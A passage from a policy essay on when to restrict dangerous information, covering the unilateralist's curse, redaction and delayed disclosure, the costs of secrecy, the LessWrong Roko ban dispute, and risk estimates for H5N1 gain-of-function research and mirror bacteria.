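Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this leads to too much publication even when everyone means well. Suppose 20 people know about an idea that would do more harm than good if it became public. Each of them has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, independently of the others, and will publish if they do. The chance that a given person stays silent is 0.95, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

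1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards publishing. Their errors are as likely to make them too cautious as too bold, but the decision depends on the boldest of them. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

The curse also limits what one cautious person can achieve. If you are one of the 20 and stay silent, there is still a 62% chance that at least one of the other 19 will publish, so your silence removes only 38% of the chance that the idea gets out. With 100 others, it removes about 0.6%.

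These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. But people who have the same training and read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case where all 20 always agree, the chance of publication is only 5%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to lift the unilateralist's curse, one of which is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This gives whoever has made a mistake a chance to find out. People may still disagree afterwards, though, and sharing is risky if the information is itself the hazard.

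They can also correct for the curse on their own. Someone about to publish should ask what the idea is probably worth, given that everyone else who could have published it chose not to. In one version of the model, the values of ideas follow a bell curve centred on zero, and people's errors in estimating those values have the same spread. If only one person could publish, they should do so if their estimate is above zero. If two people could, each should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people the threshold rises to 1.

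The third remedy is for each person to follow the group's decision, even if they still think it is wrong. Fermi did this when he held back the Columbia papers. The group might follow an existing law or custom, or take a vote. When a vote is impossible, each person can imagine one and act on the likely result. Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of the 20 may decide, the chance of a mistaken publication falls from 64% to 5%. If publication needs a majority, the chance falls to about one in two billion, though the real figure would be much higher because people's mistakes are not independent.

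When any one person can block an action, the curse leads to too much restriction instead of too little. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a paper needs the approval of 20 reviewers, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe paper dangerous, they will block 64% of safe papers. Adding reviewers increases that share. A journal that wants to avoid both versions of the curse could let a majority decide.

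However, wrongly blocking a paper is usually easier to undo than wrongly publishing one. A veto over the only copy of some data could be as permanent as publication, but such vetoes are probably rare.

The most obvious objection is that unilateral action has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, defends unilateral action more generally and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

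Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people outside the government. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting scholars' excessive deference to authority. Their argument is weaker wherever people are still too deferential. For example, an employee can't learn much about the public interest from the silence of colleagues who are all afraid of losing their jobs.

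### Delay, redaction and telling defenders first

An author can delay publishing a paper, leave out some details, or warn the people who could prevent the harm before telling everyone else. Each option has its own values of s and f, where f is the share of the benefit that restriction loses, so one of them may be worthwhile when suppressing the paper entirely is not.

Suppose publishing a paper has a one-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which is 80 expected deaths, and is expected to save 100 lives. The table uses invented figures for s and f and leaves out other drawbacks. Its last column compares each option with publishing everything at once.

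| Option | s | f | Expected lives gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the paper | 0.9 | 1 | −28 |
| Publish after a year | 0.2 | 0.05 | +11 |
| Leave out the key details | 0.5 | 0.1 | +30 |
| Tell defenders now, publish after a year | 0.7 | 0.05 | +51 |

An author who considered only suppression would publish everything, and miss three better options.

Leaving out details works best when they are hard to reconstruct and most readers don't need them. In 2011, US advisers asked for details to be left out of two papers on influenza. Omission works less well when a determined reader can fill the gaps. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, a magazine opposed to nuclear secrecy, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it, although only four governments are thought to have known the secret.

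Telling defenders first works only if they can do something useful with the warning and keep it secret. Secrecy gets harder to maintain as more people are told. If an author warns 100 people and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. The cryptographer Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but not slower research, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). The two companies' separate discoveries support her point.

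The companies had less reason for secrecy when the weaknesses did not yet threaten anyone. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

Other researchers learn from even a careful announcement that there is something to find, which may persuade them to keep looking when they would otherwise have given up. The announcement can also hint at where to look. On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised operators of sensitive networks to replace older cryptography immediately. The same day, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He inferred this because the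 agency told operators to check for most systems based on elliptic curves, but accepted two larger curves and did not list RSA, a different method.

Valsorda was trying to help other engineers protect their systems, but an attacker could have made the same inference, much as Flerov did from the missing papers. Attackers would have learned less from a vaguer advisory, but engineers would have been less sure what to replace first.

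## What restriction costs

Secrecy does some of its harm by leaving engineers unable to tell which cryptography to replace first. In the restriction inequality, the total harm from restriction is f·B + C, where f·B is the share of an idea's benefit that is lost and C is everything else that restriction makes worse. Most of the examples so far have set this total at ten lives, but that is only a guess, and it is probably far too low for some ideas.

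### The benefits people lose

An idea's benefit includes its direct uses, the defences people can build once they know about it, and the later ideas it leads to. Some of the best evidence on how much of this benefit is lost to secrecy comes from American patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in 25. The applications covered subjects from radar to synthetic materials. The office cancelled most of the orders together when the war ended.

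Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how the secrecy orders affected inventions and firms. Evidence from the chemical company Du Pont suggests that the orders kept inventions off the market for a time. Later inventors were less likely to cite patents that had been secret for long periods, apparently because a generation of follow-on inventions never appeared. Firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960.

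*Fact of the Week* (2019), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that an earlier version of the study found that inventors cited secret patents 15% more often if they dated from 1945 than if they dated from 1940. The 1940 inventions could have been secret for five years, and the 1945 ones for less than a year. If citations measured the whole benefit of an invention, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra years of secrecy destroyed about 13% of that benefit, so f was about 0.13. But this estimate leaves out whatever people would have gained from using the inventions during the war, and any research that firms were discouraged from doing.

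The orders did seem to keep inventions secret, so the country got something in return for these losses. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared elsewhere until after the war.

Restriction can also remove a defence against the danger that prompted it. A critic of LessWrong's ban thought that hiding Roko's argument made it slightly more likely that someone building a powerful AI would fail to notice the problem when it mattered.

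Losses outside an idea's own field are especially hard to foresee. In *Security Classification of Information*, a guide mainly for people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy, Quist notes that long-distance communication ultimately grew out of Galvani's experiments with frogs' legs. Someone deciding in the eighteenth century whether to restrict such experiments would not have included the telegraph in B.

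C includes money. The US government and industry spent about $5.2 billion on classification in the 2000 fiscal year. In Wilkinson's example, bednets prevent one death for every $2,000. At that rate, the same money would have prevented 2.6 million deaths. No charity could have spent that much at that rate, and most of the secrets the money protected had nothing to do with catastrophes, but the total gives some idea of how large C can be.

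C also includes bad decisions by people who lack the relevant facts. In the 1960 US presidential election, the challenger claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The government had evidence from secret flights that this was wrong, but the governing party's candidate could not reveal it, and the challenger won very narrowly. Quist thinks secrecy may have affected the result. Officials would have struggled to estimate that risk when they decided to keep the flights secret.

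### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Restricting an idea makes it harder to find out that the restriction was a mistake. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), based his best-known argument for free discussion on human fallibility. He argued that people are often wrong even when they feel certain, and that their judgement is worth something only because they can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. People who silence the other side therefore lose the main reason for trusting their own opinion, which is that others have been free to attack it.

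Mill argued that acting on an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. He was answering the objection that governments are fallible about everything, yet still levy taxes and fight wars. People who are taxed can still argue that the tax is a mistake, but a ban on discussing an idea can stop them from showing that the idea is harmless.

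Some of Mill's contemporaries said they wanted to suppress opinions for being harmful, whether or not they were false. Mill objected that whether an opinion is harmful is just as open to dispute, and depends partly on whether it is true. Similarly, the probability that a speculative way of making a weapon will lead to catastrophe depends on whether the method works, and researchers who cannot discuss it are less likely to discover that it doesn't.

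Mill's claim that censors assume their own infallibility does not fit the argument from tiny probabilities. Someone who restricts an idea because it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing disaster admits that it will almost certainly do no harm. But their estimate could be wrong, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, and Mill's point that people need open discussion to correct their errors still applies to it.

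Suppose a journal wrongly restricts an idea, and ten people die as a result each year the restriction lasts. If anyone can examine the journal's reasons, there might be a 30% chance each year that somebody exposes the mistake. The restriction would then last a little over three years on average, and about 33 people would die. If the reasons are secret and the chance is only 2%, it would last 50 years on average, and 500 people would die.

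The argument is strongest against banning all discussion of an idea. It is weaker against leaving out details, because people can debate whether a virus is dangerous, and whether a journal was right to withhold its genetic sequence, without seeing the sequence.

### The sum that nobody could check

A LessWrong commenter claimed to have calculated that Roko's idea was harmful by several orders of magnitude, but published no numbers. The commenter said that people who disagreed must be missing some vital information or have made an error, and thought both were especially likely because people did not readily share information on the topic and the topic was confusing.

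That may have been true, but it would have been just as true if the commenter had made the error. Disagreement is normally a warning that a calculation might be wrong, but here it was attributed to the secrecy and discounted.

One critic then claimed to have secret knowledge too. The critic had found several flaws in the supposed threat, and said the commenter had overlooked a factor that reduced the harm to zero, but did not say what the factor was. A reader who had seen neither side's information could not tell who was right.

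Another user suggested trusting Yudkowsky because he had earned credibility on other subjects and, if he was right about this one, explaining why would be harmful. Opponents answered that experts tend to be overconfident just outside their own field. One added that most of the ban's critics came from outside Yudkowsky's circle and so might judge the damage to its reputation more clearly, but conceded that they might have missed something about the danger.

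A good track record is some evidence, but Yudkowsky earned his by making arguments that other people could check. If nobody can ever check an expert's claims about secret dangers, success elsewhere is little evidence of how often those claims are right.

### Review by a trusted few

The best reply to Mill is that a few experts can test a judgement without involving the whole public. They can examine the dangerous details in private, try to show that the danger is imaginary, and announce only their verdict. Mill pointed out that even the Catholic Church listens to a "devil's advocate" argue against a candidate before it declares that person a saint. A closed panel could likewise appoint someone to argue for publication.

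For something like instructions for making a weapon, this is probably much better than either publishing everything or trusting one person's secret calculation. But the wartime patent orders show what can go wrong. Reviewers from four agencies examined each application, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough to make it secret. Lifting an order required all four to agree, which could take two to six months. An official account from 1945 described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Reviewers had reason to be cautious, since they could be blamed for a disaster if they released a dangerous invention, but not for the loss of a product that never existed.

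Inventors had no right of appeal during the war. In 1951 Congress introduced one and limited each secrecy order to a year unless the agency renewed it. Both changes make mistakes easier to correct without revealing anything about the invention to the public.

A small panel may also lack the right expertise. Quist warns that only a few people can review classified research, and perhaps none of them knows the field well enough to find the errors. An error in an estimate of danger could go uncorrected for years.

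Outsiders can try to supervise the panel, but they often defer to it. Since 1974 American judges have been able to examine classified documents and decide for themselves whether the public may see them. According to Quist, by 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a ruling that rejected an agency's claim to secrecy. In 1995 one appeals court approved the release of information that the FBI considered classified. The agencies may have been right nearly every time, but judges were also reluctant to overrule them on national security, and the public could not tell how much each reason mattered.

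### An argument that could justify almost anything

In the 2010 dispute, one user warned that unless people's reasoning was nearly flawless, they could use a small increase in the risk of hostile AI to justify almost anything. Another imagined someone excusing a punch in the face by claiming that the victim had been about to say something stupid and so make an AI disaster more likely. A defender of the ban, who had read Roko's post, replied that the excuse was relevant in this case.

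The critics objected to the form of the argument. Any act might slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. If that is enough to forbid an act, it forbids both publishing an idea and withholding it, and both punching the man and leaving him alone. That conclusion is false, so either a premise is wrong or the calculation has left out a downside.

Often the false premise is that the act increases the risk overall. There is no reason to think that punching people makes AI safer. In the case of the letter about 10⁴⁰ tortured people, the mistake may be assuming that harms can count without limit. The defender's reply is fair if there is specific evidence that this idea is more dangerous than its absence, because most acts have no such evidence against them.

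Other cases are harder because the premises might all be true, as in the earlier example of killing a million people to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose 100 people calculate that such killings are justified, but 99 of them have made a mistake and would save nobody, while one would save four million lives in expectation. If all 100 act, they kill 100 million people to save an expected four million. A society that refuses to act on any such argument does far better, even though it will occasionally refuse a correct one.

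Anyone doing the calculation should therefore include the harm that would result if people generally acted on such arguments. The stakes are usually much lower for restriction, but the same reasoning applies. Someone who deletes a post based on a secret estimate also makes it easier for the next person to delete one based on a worse estimate.

One LessWrong user asked what winning would be worth to people who had given up everything they valued to win. This is a reason to make H smaller in the inequality, because extinction destroys less of value if society has already become oppressive.

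### From one decision to a policy

Suppose that one idea in every hundred million leads to a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, and that restricting an idea halves this risk but leads to ten deaths. Restricting one idea would then prevent 40 expected deaths at the loss of ten lives. A rule that restricts all hundred million ideas would save four billion lives in expectation and lose one billion. Both the single restriction and the rule seem well worth adopting.

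The four billion is too high because it counts some deaths more than once. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one idea kills everyone is about 63%, as in the earlier example of a million ideas. Halving each idea's risk lowers this to about 39%, which saves an expected 1.9 billion lives. The rule would still be worthwhile if it led to only one billion deaths.

But the one billion is much less reliable, because the figure of ten lives was for restricting a single idea while all other research continued. Suppose either of two papers would lead doctors to the same cure, which would save 1,000 people. Restricting one paper loses no lives, because doctors can still read the other. Restricting both loses 1,000 lives, even though the losses from restricting each paper alone add up to zero. Adding the losses can also give too high a total. If the cure depends on both papers, restricting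 either one loses all 1,000 lives, so the total counts the same people twice.

Stopping all inquiry removes every substitute at once, along with the people who would have looked for new ones. A hundred million ideas is more than three times the thirty million papers assumed earlier for all of science so far. Nobody knows how much harm losing that much knowledge would do, but the rule is not worthwhile if the harm averages more than about 19 lives per idea.

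Restrictions also change what people choose to study. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, argue that censorship makes new ideas less available and reduces the number of people who develop forbidden ones. According to a summary by the Stockholm School of Economics, they estimate that censorship cut the average Italian scholar's publications by 43%. About half of that loss came from scholars turning to work the Church accepted, which a count of banned books would miss. These estimates depend on a model. The Church was also policing belief, so a narrow rule about weapons might discourage far fewer people.

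Bostrom argues that restriction could also weaken the norms of seeking and telling the truth, which are valuable but fragile, if people allowed themselves convenient exceptions. This cost isn't visible in any single decision. He suggests that this "norm hazard" may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness. However, secret ballots and sealed patient records have not destroyed those norms, perhaps because everyone knows about these exceptions and where they end.

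A selective rule avoids most of these losses, but someone has to decide which ideas are risky enough to restrict. If 1% of the ideas carry 90% of the risk, restricting only those would lead to ten million deaths and still save about 1.7 billion lives.

### Who benefits from a claim of danger

The people who decide what to restrict may benefit from secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders access to classified information "is the chief source of their power". Gross notes that compulsory secrecy may also help established firms if it holds back their rivals, and finds that the wartime orders affected large firms less.

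Suppose each genuine claim of danger concerns an idea with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and restricting that idea prevents 4,000 expected deaths. If each mistaken restriction causes ten deaths, the policy still saves lives on balance with nearly 400 false claims for every genuine one. But people with an interest in secrecy will not choose their targets at random. A manufacturer might call a study of its product hazardous in order to hide a deadly fault. If each false claim leads to 1,000 deaths, four of them cancel the benefit of a genuine one.

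False claims are also easy to make when the evidence can stay secret. Quist describes officials who claim inside knowledge, refuse to share it, and say that others would agree if they knew. Honest officials say this too, and sometimes they are right. Requiring officials to convince reviewers who gain nothing from secrecy would make false claims harder to sustain.

Kantrowitz thought secrecy was usually a mistake, even in military technology. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a post about his 1989 essay, summarises his view that secrecy does more harm than good in the long term, so open societies tend to develop better technology than secretive ones. In 1945, the committee that advised on releasing the Manhattan Project's research was also concerned about the long term. It thought there were probably good reasons to keep much of the science secret if war was likely within five or ten years,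 but that doing so would weaken the United States "disastrously", perhaps twenty years later.

These arguments are about staying ahead of a rival. A country with better scientists may gain more from open research than its enemies do, and so become safer. But being ahead gives much less protection against an idea that would let any small group kill everyone, unless the leading country has a working defence.

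## The calculation applied to dangerous biology

A lead over rivals gives little protection against a contagious disease, because the disease can also infect the people who made it. Research on dangerous viruses is therefore a strong candidate for restriction. It is also one of the few fields where people have published numbers for the calculation.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it is often deadly when it does. By 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). The virus had not evolved to spread reliably from person to person. In 2011 a team led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and another led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced modified versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for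 people. Fouchier described his as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert group that advises the US government. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its members worried mainly about deliberate misuse and less about accidents in other laboratories, and they thought the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the board still wanted people with a legitimate need for the details to have them.

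In March 2012 the board reversed its decision. It was again unanimous about Kawaoka's paper, but it supported publishing Fouchier's by only 12 votes to 6. *One Study, Two Paths* gives two main reasons for the change. First, the teams had revised their papers to say more about how easily the viruses spread, and the board now thought the work less dangerous. One member, Michael Imperiale, had not realised from the original that Fouchier's virus spread less readily than seasonal flu. The second reason was the difficulty of sending the missing details to people who needed them. Ken Berns, also a member, said there was no good international system for doing this and no agency willing to run one.

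The new information about the viruses lowered p in the restriction inequality. The lack of a distribution system raised f, because redaction would have kept the details from health officials as well as from terrorists. Twenty-two scientists and officials from 11 countries had also called for full publication at the end of a meeting at the World Health Organization. Both papers appeared within a few months.

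### Publishing a method and doing the experiment

Redaction would not have reduced the risk from the viruses already in the two laboratories. A published method can help someone else make a virus, either as a weapon or in a less careful laboratory. But a worker can also catch the virus during the original experiment, and that risk is the same whether or not a paper appears. Reducing it requires making the work safer, stopping it, or destroying the virus.

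*A Plea for Caution*, written in February 2012, argued against keeping the viruses, regardless of what the journals printed. It argued that they would be useful only in an unlikely situation, while an eventual escape was fairly likely and could kill millions. At a minimum, it said, only a few laboratories with the highest level of security should have them.

In January 2012, 39 researchers voluntarily agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and they later extended it to about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2014 the White House imposed a longer pause on funding for some experiments with influenza and with the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

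### Two estimates of the risk of an accident

Accidents are easier to estimate than terrorism because there are records of them. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, used these records to estimate the risk of research like Fouchier's.

Between 2004 and 2010, US laboratories with the second-highest level of containment reported four staff infections. In that time, laboratories at all levels did 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents (one laboratory-year is one laboratory working for a year). Dividing gives about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infection would spread widely at 5–60%, so the chance of a pandemic was roughly 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year.

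They thought such a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The toll would reach the higher figure if a third of the seven billion people then alive caught the virus and 60% of them died. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary that puts the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Both ends of that range use the 0.1% chance of a pandemic. With the 0.01% chance and the mildest pandemic, the expected toll would be 200 deaths per laboratory-year.

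In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier started from the same accident records and concluded that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Largest values differ by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in a million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% | 20,000 |
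| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 800 | Below 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

None of the reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier counted zero infections in 70,000 person-years of work and estimated the annual risk to be below one in 70,000 for each person. He divided this by ten because his staff handled the virus inside sealed cabinets, wore protective equipment and worked with animals in pairs. He then reduced it by 65% because they had been vaccinated, and by a further 80% because they would take antiviral drugs after any exposure. For a laboratory with ten staff, this gives about one infection in a million years.

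He then divided the chance of spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated person would shed less virus, by another 100 because his hospital would quarantine anyone exposed, and by two because the virus was adapted to ferrets, not people.

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. Seeing no infections does not show that the infection rate is below one divided by the number of years worked, and most of those years may not have involved viruses. Many of the workers in the accident records had already been vaccinated or treated, so reducing the rate for vaccines and drugs counted the same protection twice. They thought drugs and a vaccine would make an infected person about five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. They accepted that the extra precautions deserved some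 credit, but said Fouchier had no data to support the factor of ten he used for them, or the factor of 100 he used for quarantine.

They also described accidents that his precautions would not prevent. In three recent incidents, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was harmless. Sealed cabinets in Rotterdam cannot protect someone in another building who does not know what is in the tube, and nobody would think to quarantine that person. If such mistakes had even a one-in-ten-million chance per year of starting a pandemic, the added risk would be more than 3,000 times Fouchier's total. This is model error again, and it makes his figure very hard to accept as an overall probability.

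Fouchier's best evidence was his field's safety record. He knew of no recorded infections in a decade of similar transmission studies with other flu strains, and no recorded releases in a century of influenza research. He thought the cause of the 1977 flu epidemic, which some people blame on a laboratory, was unknown, and safety standards were much lower then. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that laboratories often fail to report infections. Even a perfect record would fit quite well with their estimate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 82% chance of no infections.

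Klotz (2015) showed how much the result depends on the number of laboratories. He applied Fouchier's one-in-a-million infection rate to 30 laboratories over ten years, which gives a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. In one of his examples, a pandemic that kills 140 million people has a 0.003% chance of happening, so the expected toll is 4,200 deaths. This example assumes that about one infection in ten spreads, which Fouchier would not have accepted. With Fouchier's highest figure for spread, the expected toll is about one death. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time”*, Fouchier (2015) answered that arguments like Klotz's were not valid grounds for restricting a line of research.

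### The value of the research

Fouchier argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, because natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years. Health officials who know which mutations help a bird flu spread between mammals can watch for them. He called the public health benefits substantial but did not estimate them.

Lipsitch and Inglesby doubted that the benefits were real. The CDC had sent teams to Cambodia after mutations seen in the ferret experiments turned up in H5N1 there, but nobody knew whether those strains were more dangerous than others. Critics also argued that safer research would do more to improve surveillance and vaccines. If so, B should include only what the ferret experiments add beyond that safer research.

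The two also saw a problem with Fouchier's claim that his virus would probably spread poorly between people. If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the virus is less dangerous, but the mutations are also less useful as a warning. Fouchier had already argued that the experiments could still teach virologists how flu spreads through the air. We would need to know whether doubts about ferrets reduce the risk more than the benefit.

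Suppose a natural pandemic kills ten million people every 30 years, and one laboratory's findings would reduce that toll by a thousandth. The laboratory would save about 330 lives a year, which is more than the 200 expected deaths at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range but far less than the 1.4 million at the top. With Fouchier's probability and the worst pandemic, the expected toll is about 0.04 deaths a year, so the research would be well worth doing even if it saved only one life a year.

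After the 2014 funding pause began, the US National Institutes of Health paid the company Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment of the risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the annual chance of a global pandemic from an accident in this kind of US research at 0.002–0.1%. It considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents.

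Klotz's figures imply that about 15 NIH-funded laboratories were doing such work. For that many, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would be roughly 0.15–1.8% per year, and Fouchier's would be below one in two billion. Gryphon's range is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but its lowest value is about 40,000 times Fouchier's highest. The comparison is rough because the three did not assess exactly the same experiments.

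If Gryphon was even roughly right, the probabilities in this dispute aren't tiny. One chance in 1,000 per year is the sort of risk people insure against, and one in 50,000 is still serious when millions could die. You can favour restricting these experiments without accepting fanaticism. Someone who ignored chances below 1 in 10,000 might dismiss the risk, but only if it were towards the bottom of Gryphon's range.

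The calculations also showed that most of the disagreement between Fouchier and his critics came from a few safety factors that researchers could study. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), who worked for Gryphon, called for this kind of research in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*.

But the numbers did not show that the research should stop, because nobody had a comparable estimate of the lives it would save. They also came too late to help the board in 2011, which had to decide whether a published method would help someone make a weapon. Records of laboratory accidents contain almost no information about that.

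### Deciding what to disclose

Lewis and colleagues suggest three principles for thinking about publication when nobody can estimate the probability of misuse: predict which work might produce hazardous information before doing it, consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage.

A late attempt at secrecy can draw attention to a result, as LessWrong's ban did. By the time the advisory board saw the bird flu papers, Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference. If somebody had considered the hazard before the experiment, they could have changed the design or agreed in advance who would see the results.

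Lewis and colleagues suggest judging how much a result would help an attacker by comparing it with what is already public. An attack may need several pieces of knowledge, and the most hazardous piece is usually the hardest to discover. The type of attacker also matters. A few sophisticated states could probably rediscover an easy result, so publishing it gives them little and may help defenders. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, even an easy result could be a step that most of them would never have managed. In the inequality, s is close to zero for the sophisticated states but could be high for the unskilled attackers.

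One example Lewis and colleagues discuss is a 2001 paper in which Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. This raised the fear that someone could modify smallpox in the same way. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published, while others thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine might not be enough, which encouraged work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues think that the worst case threatened civilisation, so the reasons for publishing had to be stronger than usual.

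In 2013 another team believed it had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and withheld the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers, but it also limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. As Mill would have predicted, secrecy had delayed the discovery that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. The worst case was also probably a terrorist attack rather than a global catastrophe, so Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure.

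Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors in the H5N1 case. Publishing the mutations helps a terrorist, but withholding them makes the wild virus harder to monitor. This describes the board's difficulty well, but it does not establish which threat is greater. They also recommend more caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it is usually worse than overestimating it. That is reasonable when the worst case is a catastrophe, though the toxin case shows that overestimates also do harm.

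### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from the right-handed form and its proteins from the left-handed form. Mirror life would be an organism with both reversed. Nobody has made one, and researchers who have studied the question think it will take at least another ten years.

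Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that nobody should try to make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The 38 signatories included scientists who had hoped to make such bacteria themselves. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The signatories could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread across many ecosystems and killed a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not think drugs or resistant crops could stop it.

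The group considered the benefits small by comparison. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make such molecules without a living mirror organism. The group recommended banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria and controlling a few of the steps toward creating them, but adding no new restrictions on other work on mirror molecules.

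The warning contains no estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Yudkowsky argues that an idea with no upside needs no such estimate, but the signatories allow that mirror bacteria might have some uses. A ban would therefore not be better in every outcome, and the case for it depends on the probability of catastrophe, though a small one is enough. Suppose a ban would halve the risk, and its drawbacks, including the lost benefits, would be as bad as losing 1,000 lives. If mirror bacteria could kill all eight billion people, the break-even probability is one in four million. The argument is strong partly because the proposed ban is narrow. A ban on all work with mirror molecules might lead to a million deaths by preventing the development of medicines, which would raise the break-even probability to one in 4,000.

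The signatories also wanted to prevent people from making mirror bacteria, rather than from hearing about them. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the warning, argues that the threat is avoidable only if people have common knowledge of it. Publicity creates an attention hazard, but making a mirror bacterium would require large investments and several major advances. The warning therefore gives a would-be attacker little immediate help, while funders and governments have years to act on it. The case for publicity would be weaker if a small group could make a mirror bacterium soon.

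The main objection is that the danger is speculative. "We cannot rule it out" gives no probability, and an organism that has trouble finding food it can digest might do badly outside a laboratory. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants at a US workshop in September 2025 disagreed widely about how mirror cells would fare in nature and said that significant evidence was lacking. One participant thought natural barriers might limit progress towards such an organism, and another called it premature to identify ways of reducing the risk. Researchers should be able to gather more evidence without making the organism, for example by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules.

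The workshop produced no joint recommendations, although some participants wanted clear technical milestones at which work would pause while people reviewed the evidence. A fund set up to continue discussion of the 2024 warning requested the workshop, and 11 of the signatories sit on the fund's advisory committee.

Other bodies were more definite. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders not to create mirror bacteria, as a step towards stronger government action. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, called for international guardrails well before anyone can create mirror life. The synthetic biologist John Glass, one of the signatories, said that "pretty much everyone agrees" creating it is a very bad idea. But preventing it is proving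 difficult, as Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

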